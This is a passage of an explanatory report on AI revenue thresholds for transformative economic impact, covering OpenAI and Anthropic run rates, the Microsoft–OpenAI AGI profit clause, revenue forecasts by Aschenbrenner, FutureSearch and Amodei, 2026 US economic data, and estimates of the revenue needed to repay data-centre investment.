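# AI revenue thresholds for transformative economic impact

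## What AI companies earn and why forecasters look for a threshold

Generative AI, the kind that writes text and code or makes images, was a tiny business until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Four years later, customers pay for it at a rate of roughly $200 billion a year. Some forecasters use this revenue, rather than test scores or productivity statistics, to estimate when AI will transform the economy. A customer who pays for an AI system every month presumably finds it useful, which a test score can't establish. Revenue also helps cause the progress they want to predict, because AI companies spend it on computing power for better systems.

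The forecaster chooses a level of AI revenue that would mean AI had transformed the economy (a revenue threshold), then extends the revenue trend to find the date it reaches that level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, published a simple version by its writers Josh You and Lynette Bye in August 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that if the leading companies keep tripling their revenue every year, that revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye called the calculation very naive. They argued that within those six years, either the growth has to slow or AI has to reshape the whole economy.

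The arithmetic of the last step is short:

years to the threshold = log(threshold ÷ revenue today) ÷ log(growth per year)

A world economy of $120 trillion is 600 times as large as $200 billion, so revenue that starts at $200 billion and triples every year would match it in about 5.8 years (log 600 ÷ log 3). That calculation is fairly uncontroversial. This reference is about the second step, choosing the revenue level to use as a threshold. The yearly amounts in the table at the end of this section range from $300 billion to all of world output, and revenue that tripled every year would take about five and a half years to grow from the lowest to the highest.

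### The terms

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $4 billion in October has an annualised revenue of $48 billion, even if it took in much less than that over the previous twelve months. The growth factor is the number by which revenue multiplies in a year, so a company that goes from $10 billion to $30 billion has a growth factor of 3. (Newspapers would call this growth of 200 percent.)

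World GDP is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. It includes a loaf of bread but does not count the baker's flour a second time. This report uses a round figure of $120 trillion.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, though some authors define it by a rate of economic growth. Machines that did most of the world's paid work would qualify, but software that saved every office worker an hour a week would fall well short. Definitions of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, vary, but it generally means a system that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. A system that only wrote computer programs, however well, would not be AGI, while one that could also do the jobs of an accountant, an engineer and a sales manager would come close. AGI would not necessarily be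 transformative. If a company built it but hardly sold it, neither the company's revenue nor the economy would change much.

The capture share is the part of the value AI creates that AI companies collect as revenue. If a law firm saves $1,000 a month with an AI tool and pays $200 for it, the capture share is 20 percent. Every revenue threshold depends on a guess about the capture share, usually an unstated one. $1 trillion of revenue would imply $5 trillion of value at a capture share of 20 percent, but only $2 trillion at 50 percent.

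### What the companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to take most of the revenue that goes to developers of the most capable models. You and Bye put their combined annualised revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. That revenue roughly tripled in 2024, grew by a factor of between 4 and 5 in 2025, and grew by a factor of 3.5 in about the first seven months of 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in sales very rarely even double their revenue in a year.

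You and Bye suggest that the 2026 burst came from coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision), which became good enough around the end of 2025 for large numbers of businesses to pay for them. ChatGPT had set off a similar burst earlier, when OpenAI's revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, after which its growth slowed to a tripling. On this reading, the smooth trend is a series of spurts, and whether it continues depends on how many more jobs AI systems will soon be good enough to do.

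Growth has slowed since the summer. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $81 billion on October 31. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes the October figure from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Including roughly $50 billion for OpenAI, the two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $131 billion, a quarter more than three months earlier. At that pace, it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year.

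Anthropic's actual quarterly sales show the same pattern. They were $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to documents described in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Sales reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, so quarterly growth fell from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's growth instead sped up that quarter, with sales rising nearly 50 percent to $10 billion, but then seems to have stalled.

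A few months of slower growth are weak evidence of a new trend, and the record of extrapolation in this industry is a reason for caution. Epoch AI earlier fitted exponential curves to both companies' revenue and found that OpenAI was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and Anthropic by a factor of 10, with weak signs that Anthropic had slowed to 7. The companies themselves planned for less growth in 2026, a factor of about 2.2 for OpenAI and 4 or less for Anthropic. OpenAI has ended up near its plan. Anthropic began the year at $9 billion and had grown ninefold before the end of October, so the fitted curve was much more accurate than the company's plan.

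### Two figures for OpenAI

Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue in the autumn of 2026 differ by $20 billion. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion and explained that the higher figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. OpenAI books only its own share of certain sales through cloud companies, whereas Anthropic books the full price the customer pays.

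The lower figure is better supported. *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (21世纪经济报道, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on the record in November that the company had third-quarter sales of $10 billion and annualised revenue of about $50 billion. The most recent figure, for the end of November, is also about $50 billion. It comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources, which Forlini (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. According to that report, revenue had barely changed in two months and was about 20 percent below the company's expectations.

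OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the number, and nobody outside can check the conversion to $70 billion. Investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis concluded that they lacked the information, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* (董, 2026). The dispute matters little for dating a threshold, because if revenue triples each year, an extra $20 billion on a market of $200 billion brings every date forward by only about a month.

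### Why a run rate runs ahead of sales

Annualised revenue has no standard definition. Ben Evans (2026), a technology analyst, describes Anthropic's as revenue from the previous 28 days multiplied by 13. The method in the company's filing is slightly more complicated, with a 28-day window for usage charges and a full month for subscriptions. Other companies scale up revenue from a quarter, or even a single day.

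Whatever the window, a fast-growing company's run rate will be far above what it has actually sold in the past year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, 董 reports, when its annualised revenue had already passed $9 billion. There need be nothing improper in this. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor *g* over twelve months, then

revenue over the twelve months = run rate at the end × (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ ln *g*

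If revenue triples over a year, actual sales for that year come to about 61 percent of the closing run rate. At that pace, sales over twelve months reach any given level about five and a half months after the run rate does. So a forecaster who says that AI revenue will reach $1 trillion needs to say whether that means run rate or twelve-month sales.

### A base of $200 billion

Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI market includes cloud companies and firms like Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models. The best estimate of total revenue comes from Exponential View, a research firm founded by the investor Azeem Azhar. It analysed more than 1,000 companies and estimated annualised revenue of $175 billion for June 2026, with about $110 billion of actual sales over the previous twelve months. The estimate excludes China, as 李 (2026) notes in *AI季度收入首超折旧成本，万亿美元算力豪赌步入回报验证期？*. Actual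 sales were 63 percent of the annualised figure, close to what the formula above gives for a market that triples every year. Exponential View's own growth figure is close to 200 percent, which is consistent with tripling.

Such a total can count the same money more than once. In an example from Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a customer pays Cursor $100, Cursor pays about $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI, and about $30 of the $60 then goes to a company that rents out computers. Adding up all three companies' sales would give $190 of AI revenue from $100 of spending. Exponential View removed this overlap.

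You and Bye described the market in August as approaching $200 billion, and all the dates here start from $200 billion in late 2026. That figure is probably low. A market that stood at $175 billion in June and kept tripling every year would have reached about $275 billion by the end of November, and even the slower growth of the autumn would put it near $250 billion. If the right base were $275 billion, each threshold would arrive only about three and a half months sooner.

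$200 billion is about 0.17 percent of a world GDP of $120 trillion, or one part in 600. (You and Bye wrote "around one-thousandth", a looser rounding of much the same ratio.) The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because a company's sales and a country's GDP measure different things.

Spending at this level has not yet transformed the US economy. Four Federal Reserve staff economists looked for effects in data up to about June 2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). They found that companies that make AI models already accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, and that investment in data centres had climbed sharply. The effects on jobs and productivity looked small, and most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. A threshold near today's revenue would therefore be hard to defend as a sign of transformation,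 unless the effects are delayed.

### The levels that people have proposed

The lowest amount comes from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. They reportedly agreed that OpenAI would count as having built AGI once its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. The agreement sets no number of years for earning those profits, so the figure can't be read as yearly revenue or compared with the base.

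You and Bye mention several revenue levels in passing. They put the leading AI companies one to two years away from matching the largest technology companies if revenue keeps tripling each year. At that rate, $105 billion would grow to between about $300 billion and $900 billion. Another common mark is $1 trillion, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of trillions in revenue before 2030. Yet You and Bye also give a good reason to doubt that $1 trillion would mean much by itself. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion within a year and AI then stopped improving in August 2027, You and Bye would still expect a trillion-dollar industry eventually, because more customers would adopt the systems that already existed.

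Investors need a number for a different purpose, to judge whether they will get their money back. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares estimates of how much yearly AI revenue large cloud companies must add by 2030 to justify their spending on data centres. The estimates range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion. The paper describes this as five to six times what the companies earn from AI now, but it is 12 to 15 times the base of $200 billion. The paper must therefore be using a much wider count of current AI revenue, about $500 billion. The industry could reach this threshold without changing how most people work.

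The larger amounts concern the economy as a whole. You and Bye expect that, on the present trend, AI revenue will match a year's growth in the world economy in less than four years. At 3 percent growth, that would be about $3.6 trillion. They think a new industry of more than $10 trillion a year would be dramatic for the world, however revenue relates to GDP. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, has described the total earnings of the world's workers, around $60 trillion a year, as its potential market. The six-year calculation extends AI revenue to the level of world GDP, which AI companies could hardly reach in an economy that still looked like today's.

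The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead treats revenue only as evidence of what AI can do. Its model relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. The table lists the proposals that state or imply a sum of money.

| What the level stands for | Proposer | Amount (per year unless stated) | Multiple of the $200 billion base |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractual test for AGI | Microsoft and OpenAI | about $100 billion (total profits, not per year) | not comparable |
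| Parity with the largest technology companies | You and Bye | $300–900 billion | 1.5–4.5 |
| A trillion-dollar industry | Amodei (who spoke of "trillions"); You and Bye | $1 trillion | 5 |
| Repayment of investment in data centres | Bernstein and Cummings | $2.4–3.0 trillion (added revenue) | 12–15 |
| One year's growth of the world economy | You and Bye | about $3.6 trillion | 18 |
| A new industry with dramatic effects | You and Bye | $10 trillion | 50 |
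| The world's wage bill | Mechanize | about $60 trillion | 300 |
| The whole world economy | You and Bye | $120 trillion | 600 |

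## $100 billion: the profit test in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, and a revenue mark already passed

For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI. The companies therefore needed a definition of AGI, and in 2023 they reportedly agreed on a threshold of about $100 billion in total profits. Some forecasters have used a similar-looking milestone, $100 billion in annual revenue. AI companies passed that level some months ago, so it is possible to check what happened in the economy when they reached it.

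### How AGI got into a contract

The clause goes back to July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become an ordinary product company. Instead, it agreed to license some of what it called its "pre-AGI technologies", but not AGI itself, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said in Fortune (2019) that the licensing was meant to pay for building AGI.

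OpenAI's 2018 charter already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that companies need a more concrete definition if their agreement depends on knowing when AGI has arrived. There is no list of all economically valuable work, and lawyers could dispute the meaning of "most" for years.

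The 2023 agreement set a profit threshold for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit test supplemented a definition much like the charter's, so the systems would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

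Accounts of the test differ on whether the profit must be earned. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes a model that generates $100 billion in profit, but the wording quoted by Willison requires only the ability to do so. Under that wording, OpenAI could have announced a new system and argued that it would eventually earn the money. If Microsoft had disagreed, the two would have been arguing about a forecast, and the test would have lost much of the precision that a dollar figure was supposed to provide.

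### Where the number came from

The $100 billion was not an estimate of what AGI would do to the economy. It came from a limit on how much OpenAI's investors could earn. When OpenAI (2019) set up its "capped-profit" company in March of that year, it promised investors in the first round at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. An investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. The total is then simple to write down:

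maximum total profits = sum over investors of (investment × that investor's cap)

Outsiders cannot reconstruct the $100 billion figure without knowing each investor's cap. Multiplying Microsoft's $1 billion investment by 100 gives the same number, but Fortune reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, and later investors had different caps.

Because of this origin, if OpenAI had raised twice as much early money on the same terms, its systems would have needed to be capable of earning $200 billion to count as AGI, even if the technology were exactly the same. The number makes more sense as contract design than as a definition of AGI. Once OpenAI can pay its early investors everything it owes them, they have little financial reason to object if it takes the technology back. Matt Levine, a finance columnist, joked about this outcome in 2023. In the version Willison quotes, OpenAI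 builds a superintelligence, hands the investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity.

Because the test counted total profit, a company with sales of $100 billion a year and a profit margin of 20 percent would need five years to pass it. OpenAI was heading for a loss of about $5 billion in 2024, according to heise online, and did not expect a profitable year until 2029, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but Mills notes that the figure leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. Neither company seems anywhere near $100 billion in total profit, though their combined annualized revenue now exceeds that amount.

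Even if OpenAI had earned the full $100 billion in profit, the economy might have looked much the same. Apple has made about that much in a single year, mostly by selling phones and services for them.

### The end of the clause

The companies rewrote the arrangement twice. Under the October 2025 agreement (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI could still declare that it had built AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on that declaration, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and it could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030.

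The accompanying restructuring also left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake valued at roughly $135 billion. That is more than the total profits OpenAI's early investors were supposedly due under the 2023 test.

In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they dropped the connection between AGI and payments. Under the amended agreement announced by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the technology site The Verge both read the announcement as the end of the AGI clause. A declaration of AGI now seems unlikely to change anything in the agreement.

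So nobody ever applied the $100 billion test. It is fairly weak evidence even of what the two companies believed about AGI, because they agreed to it while dividing up rights and payments.

### $100 billion a year as a forecast

Forecasters had other reasons to pick $100 billion of yearly revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by about 2027 and a race to build ever larger computing centres in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to a set of reading notes with the same title, the essay forecast that a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI at a single big technology company was plausible by mid-2026.

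In the notes, this forecast helps to justify vast spending, including a single computing cluster costing $1 trillion or more by 2030. Investors would fund this only if they expected large sales. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's predictions that AI would become the "biggest revenue driver for America's largest corporations", that share prices would follow, and that the first company worth $10 trillion might appear soon afterwards. These predictions mostly concern technology companies and their investors. Aschenbrenner expected the capabilities of later systems, which the revenue would help to pay for, to transform the world.

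FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write parts of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up its own AI research. Research on that scale would be very expensive, and FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* works backwards from the money needed. It examines whether a real company, most likely OpenAI, could earn enough, and looks for a route from about $7 billion of annualised revenue in early 2025 to $100 billion by mid-2027.

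| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8 |
| Business software that assists workers | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6 |
| Agents that do a worker's tasks | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125 |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3 |

(FutureSearch's text gives the total as $99 billion, but its rows add up to $94.5 billion.)

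The total requires revenue to roughly triple every year, which OpenAI was already close to doing. FutureSearch also notes that the record time for a company to go from nothing to $100 billion has been falling by 40 percent per decade. It concluded that subscriptions and office software could not grow fast enough, and it rejected sales of direct model access as a major source of growth. Most of its reasoning is therefore about agents, AI systems that could replace or assist five kinds of worker: personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts and other knowledge workers, software engineers, and researchers. A company could charge a good part of a salary for such a system and still save its customers money, and the world spends trillions of dollars a year on this kind of work.

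This tests whether the scenario is affordable. FutureSearch published its full forecast of OpenAI's 2027 revenue separately. The test also shows how little of the world's work $100 billion would buy. If an agent cost $20,000 a year, $62.6 billion would pay for about 3 million agents. Even if each did a whole person's job, they would fill only about one in every thousand jobs worldwide.

### When revenue passed $100 billion

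OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue passed $100 billion in about July 2026. By You and Bye's estimate, it was around $55 billion at the end of March and took about four months to double, though they warn against reading much into the exact dates. Axios (2026) reported a higher estimate from the research platform Funda of about $120 billion in late July, with Anthropic accounting for about 60 percent.

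The generative AI market as a whole reached $100 billion sooner. Exponential View estimated that it was tripling every year and stood at $175 billion in June, which implies that it passed $100 billion around the end of 2025.

No single AI developer had reached $100 billion by the date in Aschenbrenner's forecast, though he had the established technology giants in mind, and one of those might already qualify if AI revenue is counted generously. Anthropic was at about $65 billion at the end of July. At its pace since then, it would pass $100 billion around the end of January 2027, about half a year later than Aschenbrenner thought plausible and a few months earlier than FutureSearch's scenario required. FutureSearch seems to have been right about the source of revenue growth, since You and Bye attribute this year's burst to coding agents. But it probably picked the wrong company, because OpenAI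 is at about $50 billion and would have to double its revenue by June to fit the scenario.

Both forecasts seem to predict revenue well, but we would have to look at the economy to tell whether $100 billion is a useful sign of economic transformation.

### The US economy in 2026

The official figures for 2026 look like those of a fairly good year. Real (inflation-adjusted) GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026), then 2.2 percent in the second and 4.3 percent in the third (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The average is just under 3 percent. The third quarter was strong, but quarterly growth varies a lot. In 2025 it was 4 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent in the last (chart in Brown, *U.S.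 economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of the effect of AI that helps people do their jobs. In November the government first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On December 8 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised this to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. A revision of 1.3 points in about a month is a good reason to prefer the figure for the whole year, 2.4 percent. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947, and 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, three years after which ChatGPT was released.

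Two other figures in the same release fit better with a large effect from AI. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year, according to a preliminary estimate, and workers' pay fell to 52.7 percent of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. One would expect this share to fall if companies were replacing workers with software, but it has been falling since the early 2000s, so AI can't explain most of the decline.

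The job market is harder to interpret. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell, to 4.0 percent, because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Some of them may have lost work to AI and given up looking, but the November losses don't suggest this. Leisure and hospitality, where AI is not an obvious replacement for workers, lost 31,000 jobs. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, thinks the country is simply short of workers.

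### How much of this is AI

None of these statistics separates out AI. Brown attributes the upward revision to third-quarter GDP partly to consumer spending and partly to business investment driven by AI data centre construction and software. Building and equipping data centres adds to GDP even if the AI inside them turns out to be useless. Imports, which the GDP calculation subtracts, also rose faster, and much computing equipment comes from abroad. The Federal Reserve economists found only small effects on productivity and jobs.

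If the AI market tripled over the past year to reach $200 billion, it grew by about $133 billion, or about 0.11 percent of world GDP. Even if American companies made all of those additional sales, and every dollar was new output that replaced nothing else, they would directly add only about 0.4 percent to a US economy of somewhat over $30 trillion.

Customers may have gained more than they paid. With a capture share of 20 percent, the extra value would be about $670 billion, or a little over half a percent of world GDP. If the statistics captured all of it, it would make up nearly a fifth of a normal year's growth. That would be a large contribution from one young industry, but ordinary fluctuations in the American figures could still obscure it. The data can't show that AI has had little effect, but they seem to rule out a transformation that was already under way when revenue passed $100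 billion.

### Could the effects be late?

A defender of the $100 billion threshold could reply that the transformation is coming but doesn't show up in the statistics yet. You and Bye's point about diffusion, the spread of existing systems to new customers, offers some support, but their argument is that revenue lags behind what AI can do. Economic effects would lag behind revenue as well only if companies were paying for AI before they had worked out how to use it properly.

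That is plausible, because a firm can buy subscriptions for its whole staff in a week and then take years to change who does what. Similarly, American businesses bought computers in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up much until the mid-1990s.

Customers pay for AI differently than they paid for those computers, however. A company that bought a mainframe had spent the money whether or not the machine helped. Most AI customers pay by the month or by the amount they use, and a customer who got no benefit for two years would probably cancel. At least part of the benefit should therefore arrive at about the same time as the revenue.

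A long delay would also make the threshold almost impossible to test. Suppose the effects take three years to appear. Revenue that triples every year would by then have grown from $100 billion to $2.7 trillion. If productivity took off in 2029, nobody could tell whether the first $100 billion or the later revenue had caused it. A forecaster who wants to keep the $100 billion threshold would have to commit to a length of delay in advance. You and Bye expect diffusion to slow considerably after a few years, which suggests that the systems of 2026 should have had most of their effect by about 2030.

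The third-quarter jump in productivity could be an early sign of a delayed effect. A second strong quarter would make that more believable, though a boom in data centre construction could produce some of the same numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish its first fourth-quarter estimate on February 4, 2027.

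## $1 trillion: company forecasts and the revenue that would repay investors

AI revenue of $1 trillion a year would be five times today's $200 billion. The consulting firm Bain's *Market for AI products and services could reach up to $990 billion* (2024) gave 2027 as the date, though Bain seems to have counted a wider market than generative AI. Since then, two different lines of reasoning have led to $1 trillion or more. Dario Amodei extrapolates from the growth of AI and its sales. Investors start from the cost of data centres and work out what customers would have to pay for them.

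### Amodei's forecast

Amodei made the forecast in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that Anthropic's fairly cautious purchases of computing power made sense for someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars of value. Amodei disagreed, saying it was hard to imagine that there wouldn't be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030". He seems to have meant revenue for the whole industry, whose economics the two had just been discussing.

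The forecast combines a guess about when powerful AI will arrive with a guess about how soon customers will then spend trillions on it. Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any work a person does on a computer. He is 90 percent confident it will arrive within ten years and has a hunch that it will take one to three. He is less sure about the spending, which might take another year or two, or at a stretch five. His main evidence for fast adoption is Anthropic's own revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then about tenfold a year, to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025.

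In the slowest path Amodei found plausible, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. The industry reached the low hundreds of billions in 2026, two years ahead of that path. Revenue would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year to get from $200 billion to $2 trillion by the end of 2029, which is slightly slower than OpenAI and Anthropic grew even in their slower autumn. The forecast therefore looks reasonable, although Amodei noted that no company has ever kept up such growth at this size.

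Amodei would not risk Anthropic on that forecast, however. AI companies have to reserve data centres a year or two before they need them. If Anthropic had trusted the tenfold trend, it would have expected $1 trillion of revenue by the end of 2027 and ordered computing power to match. Amodei said that if revenue had then come in at $800 billion, nothing could have saved the company from bankruptcy. Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a real country of geniuses. Amodei's caution suggests that he treated hundreds of billions as the safer assumption when committing to buy computing power.

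The industry's building plans are large enough to support $1 trillion of revenue. Amodei estimated that companies were adding 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling the amount each year, which would give about 100 gigawatts in 2028, at a yearly cost of $10–15 billion per gigawatt. In his simplified model of an AI company, $100 billion of computing power supports $150 billion of revenue, because half of that computing power goes to training new models. On those numbers, $1 trillion of revenue would take about $670 billion of computing power, or roughly 45 to 67 gigawatts, which the industry would pass between 2027 and 2028. These figures don't show whether customers would want to buy that much.

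### What the data centres have to earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle build most AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at $226 billion in 2024, $381 billion in 2025 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026, a total of $1.36 trillion.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the companies bought everything at once. The answer then depends on how long the equipment lasts, what return investors require, and the margin, which here means the part of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs:

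revenue needed per year = outlay × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) ÷ margin

where *r* is the required return and *n* is the equipment's life in years. Wachter and Wachter assume a return of 15 percent and a life of four years. Repaying $1.36 trillion on those terms works like repaying a loan, and takes four yearly payments of 35 percent of the outlay, or $477 billion each. If the margin is 50 percent, customers have to pay twice that, about $950 billion a year.

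| Assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Four-year life, 15 percent return, 50 percent margin | $950 billion |
| Return of 10 percent instead | $860 billion |
| Life of six years instead | $720 billion |
| Margin of 70 percent instead | $680 billion |
| Margin of 30 percent instead | $1.59 trillion |
| Original assumptions, plus estimated 2027 spending of $1.09 trillion | $1.72 trillion |

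So roughly $1 trillion would repay the building done up to the end of 2026. That figure is probably a little high, because the five companies also build warehouses and offices. They were already spending about $155 billion a year in 2022, before the boom, and excluding that amount lowers the figure to about $630 billion. Meta and Google also use their data centres to choose advertisements, so part of the return will be counted as advertising sales instead of AI revenue.

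The revenue needed depends less on the required return, which investors often debate, than on the margin. It also depends heavily on the outlay, which keeps growing. One more year of spending raises the revenue needed by 80 percent.

### Why the estimates run from $600 billion to $6 trillion

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made a well-known early estimate of the revenue needed in June 2024. He doubled Nvidia's yearly chip sales, about $150 billion, to cover the other costs of a data centre. He then doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50 percent margin, which gave $600 billion. The calculation covers one year's purchases and includes no explicit return for investors.

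J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion is similar but is supposed to cover much more investment. According to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, it is the yearly revenue that would give a 10 percent return on the industry's expected investment through 2030. If equipment lasts four years and the margin is 50 percent, $650 billion a year would repay only about $1 trillion of spending. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank has since forecast that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 alone. J.P. Morgan must have assumed a much smaller build-out, longer-lasting equipment or a far higher margin.

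Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) observed that cloud companies can sustain capital spending of about a quarter of their revenue. It expected the world to need $500 billion of new data centres a year, which would therefore require $2 trillion in annual revenue. Bain doubted that customers could spend that much. Even if companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested the savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, revenue would fall $800 billion short.

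A year later, Bain raised its estimate to $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026). Bain used the same method but now expected spending of $1.5 trillion a year. It thought existing AI products could bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion. Chatbots with advertisements might add $200 billion, self-driving vehicles and industrial automation $400 billion, and robots and simulations $900 billion. At most, these add up to $3.3 trillion, which leaves $2.7 trillion to come from products that mostly don't exist yet.

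| Estimate | Revenue needed per year | Spending it has to support |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2024 | $600 billion | One year of chip purchases and related costs |
| J.P. Morgan | $650 billion | Investment through 2030, at a 10 percent return |
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion | $500 billion a year |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion | $1.5 trillion a year |

A Columbia Business School model estimates that American data centres alone need revenue of $3.55 trillion a year, based on nearly $9 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2032 (EconoTimes, *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*, 2026). The research firm Gartner calculates that data centres need a cumulative $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, 2026). If Gartner's total covers roughly the market counted here, starting in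 2027, revenue would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year to reach $8.5 trillion. Gartner's forecast of $3.6 trillion would imply a factor of about 1.9. Both rates are below the annual tripling of recent years, so Gartner's forecast assumes that growth will slow sharply.

These thresholds are poor signs of economic transformation because they depend on how much companies decide to build. Bain's threshold tripled in a year because planned spending tripled. If companies cancelled half their projects, the revenue needed would fall by about half, even though AI would be no closer to changing how people work.

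### Working backwards from the spending

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the hedge fund Point72, ask how productive AI must be for the companies' spending to at least break even.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. A company buys equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the required return, so the amount of equipment it wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of 2.7, companies there will want 2.7 times as much equipment. An economist can therefore work out the rise in productivity from how much equipment they are buying.

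Wachter and Wachter take the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 as the amount needed to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of it wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion worth. From 2024 to 2027 they are set to spend $2,452 billion, which has to pay for replacements as well as growth:

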